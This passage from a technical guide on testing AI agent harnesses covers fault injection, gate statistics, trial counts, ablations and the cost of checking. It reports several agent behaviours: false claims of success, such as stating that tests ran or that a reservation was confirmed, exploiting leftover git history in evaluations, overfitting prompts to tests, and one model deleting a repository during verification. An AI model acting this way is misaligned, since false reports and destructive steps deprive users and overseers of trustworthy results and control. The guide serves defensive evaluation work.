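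The tool's wording also affected how many runs were misled. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to read the reservation back raised the number from 76 to all 115. A builder who tests with helpful tool messages should therefore repeat the test with the messages the real tools return.

An agent can fail these tests without ignoring any evidence, because it may not have seen any when it made its claim. Among the 101 misled runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation before its first false statement in only 17, afterwards in 27, and never in the other 57. A harness can supply this evidence by doing the read-back automatically and showing the agent the result. The gate has to do its own read-back as well, because in 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the evidence beforehand, it was still repeating the false confirmation at the end.

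### The share of accepted runs that are bad

Fault tests show which checks work. To estimate how much bad work still gets through, the builder needs four numbers:

- p, the share of runs that fail
- f, the chance that a failed run claims success
- c, the chance that the gate catches such a run
- a, the chance that the gate rejects good work

A failed run gets through only if it claims success and the gate misses it. A good run gets through if the gate doesn't reject it. The share of accepted runs that are bad is therefore:

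```
             pf(1 - c)
-----------------------------------
 pf(1 - c)  +  (1 - p)(1 - a)
```

Here is the result for 1,000 runs with p = 0.2 and f = 0.5.

| | No gate | Gate with c = 0.8 and a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that claim success | 100 | 100 |
| Bad runs accepted | 100 | 20 |
| Good runs accepted | 800 | 760 |
| Share of accepted runs that are bad | 11.1% | 2.6% |

The gate stops 80 bad runs and rejects 40 good ones.

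The formula is correct only if every good run claims success and the gate checks each run once. If only half of the good runs claim success, the number accepted falls to 380 and the share of accepted runs that are bad rises from 2.6% to 5%. Most harnesses also send rejected work back, which gives a bad run several chances to pass. If the agent never fixes the fault and the gate has an independent 20% chance of missing it each time, 49% of these runs will pass within three attempts. This is close to the worst case, because real agents do fix some faults and a script gives the same result on unchanged work. Retries can still let more bad runs through, which is a good reason to measure c over the whole sequence of attempts.

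The builder can estimate p and f by checking the state of finished jobs by hand, and a by running the gate on work known to be correct. Estimating c is harder because real failures may come in a different mix from the injected faults, which only show how well the gate catches each kind. For example, if the gate catches every missing refund but misses every wrong currency, c depends on how often each occurs.

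### How many trials are enough

If a gate misses a share m of faults, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 60 trials, that chance is 4.6%. So at 95% confidence, 60 trials without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 5%.

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
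| 300 | 1% |

A quick rule is to divide three by the number of trials, which works well for about 30 trials or more. Five trials can still help find a broken check, because a single miss can reveal one.

The trials have to differ from each other, because a script that checks the same faulty file 60 times will get the same result each time. For the refund gate, the builder can vary the amount, the order and the place where the record is missing. Sixty full runs for each of eight faults would be 480 runs, but the builder can test the gate without the agent by saving a collection of faulty results and running the gate on those. The expensive full runs can then be kept for testing what the agent reports.

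Even many trials test only the kinds of fault in the collection. The gates in *Bounded Loops* let through none of 209 damaged results, which put the plausible miss rate at 1.8% or less. But the team had used the same kinds of damage to repair those gates. When it tried a new kind without changing the gates, 23.3% of the damaged results got through.

### Testing single behaviours

A full run is an expensive way to find out whether a new prompt has stopped an agent from running its tests. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend small tests that each check a single observable action. In their example, a test gives an agent a question about the weather in Mountain View and checks whether it calls the search tool, regardless of its answer. They suggest starting with one recent mistake, writing a test for it, and running that test in batches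 to track the pass rate over time. A single failure shouldn't block a change to the harness, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run.

For tasks with several valid solutions, they advise against requiring a fixed order of tool calls. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations similarly recommends grading what the agent produced and not the path it took. For false claims, though, part of the path matters, because "I ran the tests" is a statement about the path. A test can allow any route and still compare the claim with the log:

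```python
def check_test_claim(log, claims_tests_pass):
    if not claims_tests_pass:
        return            # "I couldn't run the tests" is acceptable
    last_edit = max((e.time for e in log
                     if e.call == "edit_file"), default=0)
    runs = [e for e in log
            if e.call == "run_tests" and e.time > last_edit]
    assert runs and runs[-1].exit_status == 0
```

A person or a model first has to decide whether the agent claims in its report that the tests pass. The function then fails any agent that makes this claim without a successful test run after its last edit.

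Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. For the research brief, half the tests should have a broken source, and the other half should cover a week that really was quiet. If every test had a broken source, an agent that reports a gap every Monday would get a perfect score.

Each trial should start from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history left by earlier trials. The guide also suggests measuring how often an agent succeeds in every one of several trials, a much harder standard than its average success rate. An agent that reports a broken source correctly 90% of the time has only a 28% chance of doing so for twelve weeks in a row.

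As with tau-bench, somebody should read the logs before trusting a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing research results, partly because a grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after corrections and with a less restrictive harness.

The two companies differ on when to begin. Mullen and Gunderman would wait until the agent can do routine work on its own code, while Anthropic advises starting early with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Anthropic's advice seems better for catching false claims of success, because the acceptance criteria exist before the first run and the team has a record of how early versions behaved.

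### Removing one part at a time

A harness with a gate, an evaluator and several reminders may pass every test because of just one of these parts, and logs from full runs can't show which. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) explains that when several parts share a prompt, removing one changes how the model carries out the others. The builder has to remove one part, run the same tasks and faults, and put it back before removing the next.

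A gate also has parts of its own. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four settings and keeps the model, tools and tasks the same:

1. The gate is off.
2. The gate checks each change and records its verdict, but lets the change through.
3. The gate returns its objection to the agent, which may try again twice. If the last attempt also fails the check, the change still goes through.
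4. The gate blocks a change that still fails and ends the run safely.

The second setting is a good way to introduce any new gate. The builder can compare the gate's verdicts with the real state for a few weeks and estimate c and a before the gate can reject anything.

Removing a part of the harness may affect another model or kind of work differently. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing the exit gate made no clear difference to a model with 9 billion parameters. For a model with 4 billion, it made no difference on the tasks used to develop the harness, but the delivery rate on new tasks fell from 88% to 73%. In *Harness^2* (2026), coding and web tasks suffered most from the loss of written skills, while office tasks suffered most from the loss of scripts.

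These studies mostly measure how many tasks the agent completes. Removing a gate can leave that number unchanged and still let more false claims reach the user, so the builder should repeat the fault tests after each removal.

### What checking costs

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven coding models. Its "completion gates" only send the agent back to check its own work and don't run tests themselves. The table gives averages across the models for two of the four types of check.

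| Type of check | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion gates that reject the first claim | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 1.60 to 1.76 times | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.56 times |
| Separate critic with a fresh context | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 1.13 to 1.25 times | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

The critic was usually the better choice, but individual results varied widely around the averages. One gate, which told the agent to run its work and check it, raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 12.0 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Each model had only three trials per task, so some of that difference is probably due to chance.

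Checking can also damage good work. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a code repository that deployed a website. When told to verify its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test and lost the deployment script. It failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction. Checks that can change something should therefore run on a copy.

False rejections also add up. If five independent checks each reject 5% of good work, together they reject about 23% of it. Even a check that almost never catches bad work may be rejecting good work every week. *Bounded Loops* proves that if a scripted gate and a model must both approve, adding the model can't let more bad work through, but it can block more good work.

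The agent may also learn to satisfy the check, as it can with visible tests. Mullen and Gunderman suggest letting a model rewrite its own system prompt until a failing test passes, using the other tests to catch new faults. This could save a lot of work, but the prompt may fit only those tests, so the builder should leave some faults out of this process.

A check can also move false claims to a later stage. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a reminder reduced unsupported claims of verification from 13 to 5 in the first phase of 510 coding runs. Over the full runs, including work resumed later, such claims rose from 22 to 32. The rise could be chance, and a single AI assistant reviewed the records. Still, a team that measured only the first phase would have reported a clear success.

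### Do better models make the checks unnecessary?

Anthropic's engineer argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions quickly go out of date. The best evidence is that newer Claude models no longer needed context resets or sprints. Arize found that GPT-4o, too, now rarely announces an action and then stops. Outdated parts can also make a model perform worse. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a web research test, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could filter its tools' output itself.

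Iannillo and colleagues, however, compared OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters and found that the larger one handled faults no better. Injected faults cut the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, though that gap may be due to chance. The agent framework seemed to matter more than model size. Two models from one family are weak evidence about future models, but Kraishan found a similar pattern. Models that reason at length before acting detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their standard counterparts.

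*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, concludes that extra structure mainly makes up for weak models on short tasks, while on long tasks it lets strong models finish work they couldn't finish without it. Old faults can also return. Arize lists February 2026 reports of OpenClaw runs with Codex in which the model said it would act but called no tool, and the harness marked the run complete.

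Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the parts of a harness that make up for a model's weak ability from the parts that supply independent evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It finds that detailed instructions and retrieval tricks tend to become unnecessary as models get stronger, whereas the need for separate roles doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength.

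| Part | What it supplies | What a better model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sprints and context resets | Help with staying coherent | May remove the need |
| Reminders to test | A habit | May remove the need |
| Separate critic | A second judgment, and sometimes new evidence | Reduces the need on easy work |
| Read-back by the harness | Evidence from outside the agent's report | Makes a failure rarer, but the report alone still can't prove the result |
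| Heartbeat | Evidence that the job ran | Nothing, because no model is running when a job fails to start |

The critic results only partly fit this distinction. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic for every model, and its reviews raised the newer Qwen3.8-Max's score on Terminal-Bench by 6.7 to 13.3 points. Simple reminders helped that model about as much there, so the prompt to check may have mattered more than the second opinion. On SWE-bench Verified, the reminders did not improve its score, while the critic added 2.3 to 5.7 points.

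A gate that uses independent evidence can still reject too many good runs for the few bad ones it catches. Suppose a new model fails in only 2% of runs and the other numbers stay the same. Without the gate, 1% of accepted runs are bad. The gate reduces that to 0.2%, but in 1,000 runs it stops 8 bad ones and rejects 49 good ones. That may not be worth it for a draft that someone will read anyway. It probably is for refunds, where a simple lookup at the provider should reject far less than 5% of good work.
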